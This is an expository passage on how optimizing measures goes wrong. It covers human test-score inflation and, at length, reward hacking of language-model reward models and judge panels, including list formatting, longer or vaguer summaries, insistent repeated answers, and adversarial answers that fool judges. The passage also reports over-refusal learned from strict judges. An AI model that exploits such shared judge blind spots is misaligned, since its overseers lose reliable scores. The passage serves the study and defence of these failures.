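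The measures in this example are perfectly accurate, so the harm comes entirely from what the reward leaves out. Rewarding more attributes raises the final total, from 10 when the reward includes one attribute to 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. In the general theorem, though, leaving out even one attribute eventually makes the outcome worse than any given level. This requires that the attributes compete for resources, that pushing any of them far enough eventually does more harm than good, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the website example, no attribute falls below zero, so the damage is limited.

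One remedy they consider is to make the algorithm leave the omitted attributes as they are, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. But on the website, where all the resources are already in use, the algorithm couldn't improve anything. Another remedy is to update the reward as the situation changes, always including the attributes that currently matter most. The designers would stop when all four attributes reached 5. To do this, they would need to track the community's well-being, which they may have left out of the reward because it was so hard to measure.

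### When does real improvement pay better than tricks?

People can also raise a score by faking the quality it measures. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider a student whose grade depends on a test and homework. Studying raises both scores, cheating on the test raises only the test score, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework score.

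Suppose an hour of studying adds 3 points to both the test and homework scores, while an hour spent cheating on the test or copying homework adds 5 points to that score alone. If the two scores count equally, studying adds 3 points to the grade per hour, and cheating or copying adds 2.5. If the test counts for 80%, cheating on it adds 4 points and studying still adds 3. The weights therefore determine whether a student trying to maximize the grade studies or cheats, though they hardly matter when someone is only ranking existing candidates on positively correlated measures.

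Sometimes no choice of weights will get the student to study. If an hour of studying added only 2 points to each score, the student could spend half an hour cheating and half an hour copying, and gain 2.5 points on each. Any grading scheme that rewards higher scores would favor cheating and copying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the student can't replace the desired effort with something that does better on the scores, a weighted sum of the scores is enough to encourage that effort.

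Real improvement has an advantage here because it raises several scores at once, and with more measures the advantage grows. The prices in the next example are invented and come from none of these papers. Someone earns a reward equal to the sum of J scores. A unit of real improvement costs p and raises every score by λ, and a trick costs s and raises one score by 1. Per unit of cost, real improvement earns Jλ/p and a trick earns 1/s, so improvement pays better when

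Jλ/p > 1/s.

If λ is 0.6, p is 4 and s is 0.5, a trick adds 2 to the combined score per unit of effort. Real improvement adds 1.5 with 10 measures and 3 with 20, and it overtakes tricks at 14 measures. If tricks become easier and s falls to 0.1, real improvement needs 67 measures to overtake them.

Optimizing the combined score favors real improvement over a trick only if the trick affects less than λs/p of the total weight, which is 7.5% with the original values. With twenty equally weighted measures, a trick that raises one measure affects 5% of the weight, so improvement is favored. But if one of the twenty carries 20% of the weight, a trick on that measure is favored instead. The same is true of a trick that raises two of twenty equally weighted measures at once, because it affects 10% of the total.

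A trick that raises every measure by 1 yields a reward of J/s per unit of effort. With 20 measures, that is 40, compared with 3 for real improvement. Adding measures doesn't reduce the trick's relative advantage, because both rewards grow in proportion to J. If all twenty graders give higher marks to answers that cite a manual, the chatbot can raise all twenty marks by adding a citation.

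## When test scores rise, does the ability behind them rise?

People who take an intelligence test a second time usually do better. According to the review *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, the average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when they get the same questions again, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they get different ones. On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, these gains are about 6 points and a little over 3 points. If the new questions differ from the old ones only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as with identical questions.

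The meta-analysis *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* repeats three possible explanations for higher scores on a retest, from earlier work by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad. The ability itself may have improved. People may have learned tricks that work only on this kind of test. Or something irrelevant, such as nerves, may have lowered their first score, in which case the second is more accurate. Because all three raise the score, researchers have to look at which tests go up and by how much to distinguish between them.

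### Do the gains follow the loadings?

As with Spearman's schoolboys, a rise in the common factor should improve every score in proportion to its loading. Arthur Jensen's *method of correlated vectors* looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. Run a factor analysis on each set of scores, before and after, to get every subtest's loading on *g*.
2. Check that the two lists of loadings are similar.
3. Divide the average gain on each subtest by that subtest's standard deviation.
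4. Correlate the gains with the loadings across the subtests.

Users of the method read a strong positive correlation as a sign that *g* went up, and a negative one as a sign that people improved only on particular tests. *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) applied it to 64 studies in which people took the same tests twice. Gains were largest on the subtests with the lowest *g* loadings. After correcting for measurement error and similar problems, the researchers found a correlation of −1.00 and concluded that the gains had nothing to do with *g*.

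The correlation alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Suppose that *g* rises by half a standard deviation, and that people also learn tricks that help more on the subtests with low loadings.

| Subtest | Loading | Gain from *g* | Gain from tricks | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

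The total gains correlate at −1 with the loadings, even though more than two-thirds of the improvement came from *g*. The method can also mislead in the other direction. Gains of 0.33, 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30 would correlate perfectly with these loadings, but they are nearly equal, whereas a rise in *g* should produce gains in the ratio 8:7:6:5.

Two other weaknesses are statistical. Random error in a subtest lowers both its loading and its standardized gain, which pushes the correlation upward whatever the cause of the gains. The sample size is also the number of subtests, usually about a dozen, however many people took the tests. With 11 subtests, an observed correlation of −0.38 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.80 to 0.28.

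A *latent-variable* model avoids some of this by fitting the averages and the correlations together. Researchers can then check whether a single rise in the factor, multiplied by each test's loading, reproduces the gain on every test. Estrada and colleagues (2015) did this with 477 university students who took four intelligence tests twice, four weeks apart. In between, one group had 18 practice sessions on memory tasks, another had 18 on speed tasks, and a third had none. All three groups improved, but a rise in the common factor could not account for the gains. Reeve and Lam (2005) had already found that estimates of ability stayed stable over repeated testing while scores rose. These studies therefore provide better grounds for te Nijenhuis and colleagues' conclusion about practice.

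### Is the test still measuring the same thing?

IQ scores have also risen from one generation to the next, by roughly three points per decade over much of the twentieth century. This rise is called the *Flynn effect*, after the researcher James Flynn. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013) applied the method of correlated vectors to 11 sets of results from five papers, covering 16,663 people. The correlation between loadings and gains was −0.38, which is still negative but weaker than for practice.

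To compare generations properly, researchers check for *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same level of the underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. In the common-factor equation, this requires one more term:

score = intercept + loading × F + e.

The *intercept* is the average score of people for whom F is zero. If the intercepts and loadings are the same in two generations, a difference between their average scores must come from F. Stricter versions of this condition also require the e terms to vary equally in both generations.

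Suppose a vocabulary test includes several technical words that later became common on television. People with the same verbal ability would now score higher, so the intercept has gone up. To detect this, analysts need other tests. If an increase of one standard deviation in F adds 8 points to each of four tests, and the gains over thirty years are 4, 4, 4 and 9 points, the simplest explanation is that F rose by half a standard deviation and the intercept of the last test rose by 5 points. The data would also fit a much bigger rise in F and a fall in the other three intercepts, so analysts have to assume that most of the tests relate to F as they did before.

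Correlations within each generation can't reveal a shift like this, because it moves everybody's score by the same amount.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined five sets of data, including Dutch adults' scores from 1967 to 1999. Invariance failed in all five. Scores on some subtests had shifted by an amount that a change in the common factors didn't explain. Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, compared generations at the same age on two tests in which people continue a series of letters or words. Invariance failed there too, as their theory of how people solve such problems had predicted.

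Ability may have risen even when invariance fails, and some recent gains have met a limited form of invariance. In *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) studied 1,392 Austrian residents tested between 2005 and 2018. Scores rose in every area, by 0.21 to 0.91 standard deviations. Answers to individual questions were available for 2011 and 2018, and the questions within each subtest measured the same thing in both years, so it's unlikely that a few questions had simply become easier. But the researchers checked each subtest separately, so we can't tell from this result whether the gains came from a general ability. The gains were uneven, with numerical reasoning improving most and verbal comprehension least. The subtests also correlated slightly less by 2018, though the change was small enough to be chance.

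Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, have unusually good data for this question, from 1,187 twins in Louisville, Kentucky, who were tested between the ages of 7 and 15 on three successive versions of the same children's test from 1957 to 1999. General ability seemed to rise by about 3 IQ points per decade, but on 8 of 11 subtests the gain was larger or smaller than the subtest's loading on general ability predicted. Coding, in which children match symbols at speed, rose by the equivalent of 3.25 points per decade more than expected, and vocabulary by 3.25 less. These figures depend on a single-factor model that fitted the data poorly, scoring about 0.62 on a common index of fit for which the usual guideline is 0.95.

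Some psychologists call such gains "hollow" because test scores rose without a matching rise in *g*. Giangrande and colleagues disagree. They point out that iodine deficiency and brain injuries also affect some abilities more than others, and nobody calls those losses hollow. They add that intelligence need not be the same thing as *g*, and that some theories, such as mutualism, allow for uneven gains.

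The argument works if the children got better at the skills behind the subtests. A generation that reasons better about patterns has gained something even if its vocabulary hasn't changed. But a subtest is a narrow sample of a skill, and a child may get better at the tested tasks without getting better at the wider skill. Schools have more reason than most institutions to produce that kind of improvement.

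### Teaching the sample

A school test can't cover a whole year's work, so it covers a sample of it. In a talk reported in *Testing Expert Sees 'Illusions of Progress' Under NCLB* (Cech, 2008), the Harvard researcher Daniel Koretz said that if officials tell teachers that results on the sample are what matters, the teachers will concentrate on the sample.

For example, a mathematics curriculum might have 200 skills, of which the test regularly covers 40. Pupils who have mastered 60% of the curriculum would score about 60% on the test, as long as nobody treats those 40 skills differently. If teachers drill the 40 until pupils know 90% of them, they have less time for the rest, and mastery of those skills might fall to 55%. The test score would then rise by 30 points, but mastery of the whole curriculum would rise by only 2, to 62%. If mastery of the rest fell to 50% instead, overall mastery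 would drop to 58%. *Score inflation* is the part of a gain that doesn't reflect better mastery of what the test is supposed to represent.

To check whether ability has risen along with scores, researchers need a second test that teachers have little reason to prepare for. In the United States they use the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, which tests samples of pupils in each state with questions based on national guidelines. Schools get no NAEP scores of their own, so they gain little by drilling for it. Koretz said that in Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, although the state had designed its test to measure similar skills.

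The stakes were higher in Texas, where pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compares the reading scores of fourth-graders in 1994 and 1998. On the TAAS, different racial and ethnic groups gained between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 and pupils of color 0.15, close to the national trend. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose more on NAEP, by 0.25 to 0.43, but the TAAS gains were again larger. By 1998, the gap between Black and white pupils was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly.

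Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, two in science and one in mathematics, to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS.

| Correlation | Between students | Between school averages |
|---|---|---|
| The three other tests with one another | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| TAAS tests with the other tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
| TAAS mathematics with TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

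School averages contain less random error than individual scores, so correlations normally get stronger at that level, as they did for the three other tests. For the TAAS they almost disappeared, possibly because schools prepared for it to different degrees. Coaching that raises every pupil's score in a school by the same amount doesn't change the order of pupils within it. But school averages on TAAS mathematics had a standard deviation of only 3.8 points, compared with 13.6 for pupils, so a gain of a few points from coaching could easily change the order of the schools.

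The students' scores also fail one of Campbell and Fiske's checks. TAAS mathematics correlated at 0.81 with TAAS reading but at only 0.46 with the other mathematics test, so the two TAAS tests shared something other than subject matter. Klein and colleagues warn against generalizing from these schools, which they didn't choose to be representative. With 20 schools, an observed correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.45, though that would still be well below the correlations among the other tests.

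### High stakes or poor security?

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research, accepts that score inflation happens but disputes the cause. His *The Source of Lake Wobegon* revisits a 1987 finding by John Cannell, a West Virginia physician, that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial achievement tests. Districts bought these tests and gave them without outside supervision. They could show teachers the questions beforehand, allow extra time, and use the same form year after year.

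Phelps argues that only one of the tests in Cannell's data had high stakes by the usual modern definition. The others had no official consequences for pupils or teachers, so high stakes can't explain their inflated scores. He also found that inflation was greatest in states with traditionally low achievement, whether or not a state had a separate high-stakes test. He blames lax security and accuses education researchers of ignoring cheating.

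Part of this dispute is about the word "stakes". The researchers Phelps criticizes used an older definition of high stakes, which included tests whose results newspapers published. Phelps writes that administrators advertised high scores as evidence of their own performance. His evidence shows that scores can become inflated without official rewards or punishments, but it doesn't show that this happens without pressure. States with low achievement may also have felt the most pressure to look better.

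Better security cannot stop all score inflation either. Texas wrote a new test every year, but each version closely resembled the last, and the state published the questions afterward. Teachers could drill pupils on the published questions without breaking any rule, and the retest studies suggest that this raises scores when the new questions differ only on the surface. However, Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils, and some cases of cheating were documented in the state. Klein and colleagues considered narrow preparation a plausible explanation for the gains but said they did not know what had actually caused them.

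Extra questions inside the test could help separate the two causes. IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011) describes a five-year project, led by Koretz, to build such "self-monitoring" tests. The researchers first look through old tests for predictable patterns that teachers could exploit. They then add *audit items* to the official test to compare each school's gains on the usual questions with its gains on the audit items.

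Suppose a test always asks for the slope of a line drawn on a grid, and pupils learn to count the squares. An audit item might give two points in a table instead. If correct answers to the usual question rise from 50% to 80%, and correct answers to the audit item rise from 40% to 45%, most of the improvement on the usual question probably came from coaching on its format. Similar gains on both wouldn't rule out cheating, because a teacher who saw the whole test in advance or changed pupils' answers could raise both scores. The designers also have to keep changing the audit items, because teachers would otherwise start preparing pupils for those too.

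### Fifteen years of state tests

Kentucky and Texas drew attention because their gains were so large, and according to Koretz, officials elsewhere often refused to let researchers study their tests. *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) is much broader. It compares 628 pairs of two-year trends on state tests and NAEP from 2009 to 2024, in reading and mathematics in grades 4 and 8. It excludes 2019–2022 because of the pandemic, as well as trends interrupted by a change of test.

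State scores rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Two earlier studies, one of data from the 1990s and one of data from 2003 to 2005, both found a difference of 0.08. In Texas, the difference in fourth-grade reading was at least 0.18 over four years, or 0.09 every two years.

The trends on the two tests also agree fairly well on which states improved most. They correlate at 0.45 over the whole period and 0.58 since 2015, before allowing for *linking error*. This error arises because states change the questions every year and have to estimate how hard the new ones are. If an estimate is slightly wrong, every pupil's score shifts and the state seems to improve or decline. Reardon and colleagues estimated the size of the error from how much trends differed between grades in the same state, using NAEP to judge how much of that variation was real. Allowing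 for linking error raises the correlation since 2015 to between 0.74 and 0.83.

Those figures may be somewhat too high. If schools coach more in some grades than in others, state trends would differ between grades in a way that NAEP trends don't, and this method would count the difference as linking error. Even so, the states with the largest gains on their own tests generally made larger gains on NAEP too. This is the best evidence available on ordinary state testing, and it doesn't support the idea that scores under pressure lose their connection to learning.

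Two tests' trends can be highly correlated even when their gains differ in size. The variances that reardon and colleagues report imply that, after allowing for linking error, an extra gain of 0.10 on a state's test goes with an extra gain of only 0.04 to 0.05 on NAEP. Over the whole period, scores rose by an average of 0.046 every two years on the state tests and fell by an average of 0.005 on NAEP. A parent could have learned from the state scores roughly which states were doing better than others, but would have been wrong to conclude that pupils in general were improving.

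Inflation is one possible reason for the difference, and Reardon and colleagues don't claim it is the only one. A state's test follows the state's own curriculum, so pupils may also have made real progress on material that NAEP doesn't cover. To decide how much of the 0.05 is inflation, researchers would need something like audit items based on the state's curriculum.

State scores can still help estimate progress on NAEP if analysts correct them. NAEP typically tests only about 1,750 pupils per state in each grade and subject, so its two-year trends have a typical error of 0.047 standard deviations. Using the state's trend unchanged would give an error of 0.087. Subtracting the average difference between state and NAEP trends lowers this to 0.074, and also shrinking unusually large or small trends toward the average lowers it to 0.033, which is below NAEP's error. When reardon and colleagues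 predicted periods they had not used to fit the model, the method's error was smaller than NAEP's for 2022–2024 but slightly larger for 2015–2017 and 2017–2019.

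## Are several reward models harder to game than one?

NAEP is a useful check on state tests because schools have little reason to prepare for it. An AI developer can also add graders to the reward itself. If a chatbot is scored by five reward models at once, a trick that works on only one of them adds much less to its reward. How much this helps depends on how many tricks work on only one model.

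### How one reward model fails

The rise and fall of the gold score in the experiments by Gao and colleagues follows simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL between the optimized model and the starting one, then for best-of-n

gold score = d(α − βd).

Here α is how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β is how quickly the improvement runs out. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, best-of-6 raises the gold score by 0.8, best-of-1,400 by 1.25 (the maximum), and best-of-60,000 by only 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully on values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), so the score falls more slowly after its peak.

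Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score and reduced overoptimization. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, so it worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

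### Five reward models instead of one

A bigger reward model needs a bigger language model to start from, which is expensive. Coste and colleagues instead trained five small reward models from the same language model on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to their variance.

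The scores in this table are invented, and the penalty is half the variance.

| Answer | True quality | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Fools one model | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Good, but one model underrates it | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Fools all five | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8 | 8.0 |

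The mean ranks the answer that fools one model above the ordinary answer. The minimum and the penalty avoid this mistake, but they rank the good answer below the ordinary one because one model scores it too low. All three rules give first place to the answer that fools every model.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the minimum and the penalty showed no overoptimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Using the mean did lead to overoptimization with wrong labels. With correct labels, the ensembles' gold scores at the end of the run were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With wrong labels, they were up to about 75% higher. These differences would be smaller if the single models were stopped at their peaks.

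Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final gold score much worse. If a KL penalty mainly works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, the ensemble may have delayed the decline in gold score, and the KL penalty may in effect have stopped training before that decline began.

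Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles of reward models can effectively counter overoptimization. But the wrong labels in their training data were random, so the five models had no consistent bias to learn. Human raters do have consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, and five models trained on the same ratings can all learn them.

### Models with a common origin

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and varied how much the reward models had in common. Before a reward model learns from preferences, it goes through *pretraining* on a large amount of ordinary text. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each language model five times as a reward model, again with different seeds,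 which gave them 25 reward models per task and size.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They disagreed much more about answers that optimization had selected. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models usually scored the chosen answer higher if they shared pretraining with the model that chose it. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is good when the models share their pretraining.

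The researchers compared single reward models with ensembles of five on summarizing Reddit posts. When a single reward model chose the summary in best-of-n, a larger reward model scored that summary higher than one from the unoptimized model 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% for ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the larger model's scores sometimes fell as the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining.

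The larger reward model learned from the same preferences as the smaller ones, so it may have missed the same flaws. When the researchers used a separate language model, PaLM 2, to judge the answers instead, they found more reward hacking.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining failed to stop five hacks:

- Chatbot answers turned into lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, whether people had preferred or rejected them, but after training it was about 50%.
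- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long.
- Those summaries also copied longer passages from the original posts.
- Summaries of news articles, which the researchers rewarded for factual consistency, became shorter.
- The news summaries also left out more numbers, which made them less specific and harder to get wrong.

Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to answers with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty well when two answers are close in quality, but underestimate it for answers unlike any in the training data. Optimization can move the chatbot toward such answers, and the reward models may then all score them wrongly in the same way.

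### Low disagreement can hide a large error

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab worked out what disagreement between judges can reveal about the error that optimization exploits. As before, each judge's error has a shared part, c, and a specific part, u, so the average of J judges has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. If the judges have no other consistent differences, its expected value is

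(J − 1)/J × Var(u).

This formula doesn't include the shared error because that error moves every score by the same amount. In this example, two panels each have five equally accurate judges, with an error variance of 1.25 per judge.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of shared error | 0.25 | 1 |
| Variance of specific error | 1 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between judges' errors, ρ | 0.2 | 0.8 |
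| Expected disagreement | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Error variance of the average | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Panel B's judges agree much more, but their average is less accurate. The last row gives the effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), using the formula Kohli applied to votes. For scores, the average's error variance is one judge's error variance divided by this number, so the average of Panel B's five judges is hardly more accurate than one judge's score.

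As the earlier proof showed, we can't detect panel B's problem from the scores alone. The penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because it would lower the scores of answers on which panel A's models disagree but not of those that panel B's models wrongly rate highly.

Afrin and Shihab also limit the damage this error can do in best-of-K, where K is the number of answers. If v is the error variance of the average and the errors are normally distributed, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

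√(2v log K)

on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the question. For 100 answers, the limit is 2.0 for panel A and 3.1 for panel B. For 10,000 answers, it is 2.9 and 4.4. Squaring the number of answers therefore raises the limit by only about 41%.

On average, the winner's quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice that limit. These guarantees can be very loose. In the earlier calculation for normally distributed quality with panel A's variances, the winner of 100 answers had a score only 0.94 above its quality, and its quality was 0.43 below the best answer's.

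Adding judges lowers v, but never below Var(c). With unlimited judges, panel A's limit for 100 answers falls from 2.0 to 1.5, while panel B's falls only from 3.1 to 3.0. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, under assumptions they call mild, averaging n reward models brings the result of optimization toward the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. Those assumptions must rule out shared error like panel B's, because the average of many models with such error approaches quality plus the shared error.

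The limit for best-of-K also requires the judges' errors to be as small on the answers in the search as they were when the developer measured them. Training can break this condition, because the language model changes in response to the scores and may start producing answers on which the judges are much less accurate. Afrin and Shihab don't extend their guarantee to that case.

### Measuring shared error from outside

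Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality, such as an expert's marks, an *anchor*. Adding a second anchor with unrelated mistakes can improve the estimate of the panel's error. In their simulation, the average score of four judges had a true error variance of 0.625. The estimate was 1.63 with one anchor whose own error variance was 1, and 0.62 with two such anchors.

Finding two suitable anchors is harder in practice. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families. The models' rankings of answers correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics problems but at −0.21 on open-ended questions. Two reasonable measures of quality with unrelated errors should correlate positively, so at least one of the models was a bad anchor for open-ended questions. The estimated loss from choosing the panel's favorite was 4.0 when measured with one model and 7.3 with the other.

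Mathematics problems have exact answers, so there is no need to trust a reward model as the main anchor. Afrin and Shihab used such problems to calculate a guaranteed limit on the panel's errors, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful for any panel they tried. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

Afrin and Shihab's audits also found that real reward models are far from independent. Four models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent judges when they measured errors against another reward model. In best-of-32 selection, using all four models instead of one reduced how much the winner's score overstated its quality, from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model writing the answers and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The quality gap between the winner and the best available answer shrank much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from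 1.72 to 1.45. These figures are rough because the outside reward model also makes mistakes.

A separate test used mathematics problems with exact answers and a small language model that solved only about 3% of the problems on a single try. Picking the one of 32 tries with the highest average score from five reward models gave the right answer 10% of the time, while a perfect judge would have reached 37%. Panels of five did better than single reward models by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8.

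### The mean or the minimum?

Using the minimum score protects against an answer that one reward model greatly overrates, because the minimum is too high only when every model overrates the answer. But the minimum is noisier than the mean. With panel A's variances and normally distributed errors, the minimum of five scores correlates with quality at 0.77, compared with 0.83 for their mean. The minimum of five is therefore about as accurate as the mean of two.

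This trade-off may explain why the experiments disagree. Taking the minimum worked well for Coste and colleagues. Their reward models were small and often learned from random wrong labels, so each model probably made large errors that the others didn't share. In their reinforcement learning runs, optimizing the mean multiplied the variance among the five models' scores by about 2.5 to 3, which suggests that the language model was exploiting the errors of individual reward models. In the runs with wrong labels, adding the penalty limited the rise in variance to about 20%.

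Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall than the alternatives, though the differences were generally small. The mean was usually the best or close to it. Cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on the Reddit task. Afrin and Shihab could not distinguish the rules by accuracy, since the minimum chose a correct answer 10.8% of the time and the mean 10.0%.

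Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to be comparable. Training on preferences fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so one reward model may score everything on a topic three points lower than the others. That model would then set the minimum for nearly every answer on that topic. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

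The median is a reasonable compromise. In the invented table, it correctly ranks the ordinary answer, the answer that fools one model and the good answer, while the mean and the minimum do not. But adding the same error to all five scores raises the mean, minimum and median equally, so none of them corrects the score of the answer that fools all five models.

How the scores are combined matters more when they measure different things. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found that adding a brevity reward to a correctness reward could teach a model to give very short wrong answers. If the model received the lower of the two rewards instead, brevity alone would earn no reward.

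### One model made out of several

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much compute to run as one. Averaging the models' parameters instead of their scores takes less because it produces a single model. An earlier method called WARM does this with separately trained reward models.

Fu and Xue (*UMM-RM*, 2026) build the variety into one model. They copy certain layers of a language model eight times and train the copies, or *experts*, on human preferences. One expert processes every word, and the model also sends each word to two, four or six of the other seven. After training, they average the experts into one set of layers, giving 75% of the weight to the expert that processed every word.

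In reinforcement learning with a small reward model, the versions that used four or six experts per word generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or an ensemble of four, however the researchers combined the ensemble's scores. But the gold scores of these versions also peaked and then fell. When Fu and Xue skipped the merging step, the gold score with six experts generally kept rising, so merging may have removed some of the protection against gaming.

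The evidence for the method is weak in two other ways. The gold model was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this kind of evaluator misses some hacking. The single reward model in the comparison was also poor. On one test of helpfulness, it picked the answer people preferred only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

### Panels of language-model judges

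Language-model judges can make correlated errors even when they come from different companies, unlike five reward models that started as copies of one language model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each chose the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. In the main test, five much weaker open models judged each pair with two prompts, and the resulting ten judgments per pair were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

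The errors of the strong and weak models had an average correlation of only 0.07, so adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three strong judges from different companies reached 93.3% by themselves. The effective number measures how independent the judges' errors are, so it can rise even when the added judges are often wrong.

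The average correlation can also hide a problem in part of a panel. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting method.

Training a model against a panel of judges can turn a doubt the judges share into a rule the model follows. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned half a point. To discourage guessing, Yue and Vance made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the original model's answers.

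The strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only twelve such capitals that the model being trained already answered correctly. A panel of five judges, whose majority vote served as the reward, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. On questions outside the training set, the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had named correctly before training. Strictness alone explains part of this, since adding random rejections to an exact answer key led to refusal rates of 19% and 50%. The judges also tended to reject the same correct answers, even though they came from different laboratories. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the others also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

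This loss would be easy to miss, because models trained with strict judges refused about as many questions they knew the answers to as models trained with equally strict random rejections. The judges only changed which questions the models refused.

Yue and Vance got better results without any judge. They rewarded a model for giving the answer that most of its samples gave before training, and for abstaining when the samples disagreed. This earned about as much true reward on new questions as training with an answer key, and the models refused only about one in ten of the former capitals. But this method can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

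A judge outside the panel may not detect the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes language models that learned to write adversarial answers while training against judges that reason before giving a verdict. These answers scored well with a separate gold-standard judge and on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that also uses a language model as its judge.

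Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, followed a panel long enough to see it fail. They trained a small model on school mathematics. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" At first the evaluator was the model itself. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with an answer key. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to repeat its final answer and insist it was the only logical conclusion.

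The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly. Averaging logarithms is already a fairly cautious rule, since three evaluators that assign a probability of 90% and one that assigns 0.1% give a much lower reward than four that assign 50%. Even so, a low score from one evaluator was not enough to prevent the collapse.

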